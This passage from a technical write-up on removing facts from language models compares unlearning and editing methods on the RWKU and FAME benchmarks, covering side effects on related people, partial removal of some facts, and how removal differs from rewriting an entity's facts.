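They did test removal on 100 famous people from RWKU, a benchmark for entity-level unlearning. The table shows how closely Llama 3 8B's answers matched the correct ones, in percent. The scores should be low for the removed person and high for related facts.

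| Method | Removed person | Related facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| In-context unlearning (prompt only) | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |

Consistency-aware editing had the best balance between removing facts about the entity and preserving related facts, although the prompt-based method removed slightly more and the other editing methods preserved more.

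Some facts were still accessible through reverse questions, such as those that describe the person and ask for the name. The score on these questions fell from 0.88, but only to 0.30. A model that answers "unknown" may also still contain the facts, because the edit could block access to them from the name, much as suppressing an entity cell does.

Removing one person also affected others. When the researchers removed five people in sequence, the earlier removals stayed in place, which they take as a sign of robustness. But removing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57 before the researchers had tried to remove Chan. Removing Chan then lowered the score for the next person on the list from 0.76 to 0.26.

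### Removing only some of the facts

A person might want their address removed from a model, but not their films. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, with 1,000 invented actors and directors. Each has 20 facts, including a birthplace, a breakthrough project and a phone number. The researchers trained two Llama models on these facts, then tried to remove either everything about some people or only some facts about individual people. For comparison, they also trained models without the facts they were trying to remove.

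The percentages in the table, calculated from the published scores, show how far each method moved the original model's answers towards those of the reference model. At 100%, the answers would match the removed facts only as closely as the reference model's answers do. Both methods train the model away from the facts to remove. Gradient difference also trains it on the facts to keep, while KL minimisation penalises changes to its predictions on those facts.

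| Model and method | All facts about a person | Only some facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, gradient difference | 31% | 5% |
| 1B, KL minimisation | 82% | 31% |
| 3B, gradient difference | 44% | 47% |
| 3B, KL minimisation | 42% | 40% |

In the smaller model, partial removal was much harder and was not selective. KL minimisation lowered the score from 79.5 to 64.6 on the facts it was meant to remove, and from 79.1 to 63.8 on the facts it was meant to keep.

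Training the smaller model to say that it doesn't know produced an even larger contrast. The score for the facts targeted for removal fell from 79.5 to 0.1 when the targets were all the facts about a person, but only to 65.4 when they were just some of those facts. The model apparently learned to refuse any question containing certain names, but not to refuse questions about only some of a person's attributes. Refusals can also reveal that the model once knew something, whereas the reference model gives plausible wrong answers.

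The larger model shows no such difference for the two methods in the table. Its size may not be the reason, because it also reproduced the original answers much less closely before removal, scoring about 49 compared with the smaller model's 80. Its partial-removal scores for the refusal method are the same as those for ordinary fine-tuning on nearly every measure, which may be an error.

### Removal compared with rewriting

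The two tasks make different demands on an editor:

| | Removing an entity | Rewriting an entity |
|---|---|---|
| New answers | The same one for every question | A different one for each relation |
| Facts the editor overlooks | May disappear with the rest | May keep old values that contradict the new ones |
| Errors in the editor's text | False facts seem to do little harm | Contradictions weaken the edit |
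| Related entities | Should stay the same | Some have to change too |

Removal can take advantage of what an entity's facts share, because it doesn't have to distinguish between relations. If an edit blocks access from the name "Paris", the model loses the city's country, language and mayor together, including facts that nobody listed. After a rewrite, the name still has to lead to a separate value for each relation, and those values have to be consistent with each other. Partial removal is closer to rewriting, because the model still has to distinguish between the entity's relations.

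With SDF, the editor chooses compatible values in the description before training, which avoids reconciling separate edits later. But none of these experiments rewrote all of an entity's attributes and then checked whether they were consistent with one another.

An editor could also remove the old facts before training on the new documents. That might stop old values from resurfacing, but if the removal had taught the model to answer "unknown" whenever it saw the name, the new training would have to undo that as well.
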